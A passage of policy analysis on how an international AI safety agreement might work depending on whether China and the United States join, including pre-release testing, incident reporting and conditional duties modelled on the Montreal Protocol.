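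An agreement that includes China but not the United States is the least likely case. China would gain little by holding back its own developers while American ones carried on, and Britain would be risking AISI's access to American models for an agreement that did not cover them. Such an agreement would still be useful, because a test before release may be the last chance to stop a dangerous Chinese open-weight model. Members of the two camps could still use the same tests and incident forms without joining the same organisation, and a country that belongs to both, such as Kazakhstan, could pass warnings between them.

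If the United States and China both joined an agreement, neither would fall behind the other because of a delay. They could then consider measures that would be reckless for either to adopt alone, such as a waiting period before AI helps to train its successor. Exclusion would also become a serious threat to a third country that offered to host developers who wanted to escape the rules. Middle powers would have less influence over such an agreement, but they could supply inspectors, since each of the two powers might admit an engineer from Singapore or Norway to a data centre where it would never admit one from the other.

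Negotiators do not have to know in advance which of these cases will occur. The Montreal Protocol took effect only after countries with two-thirds of consumption had joined, and an AI agreement could attach a similar condition to each duty. Members could share incident reports from the first day, start the testing period when the United States joined, and accept limits on training only when China had joined as well. No member would then have to restrain its developers while the main competitors remained free, and the United States and China could each see what the other would have to do in return for its joining.
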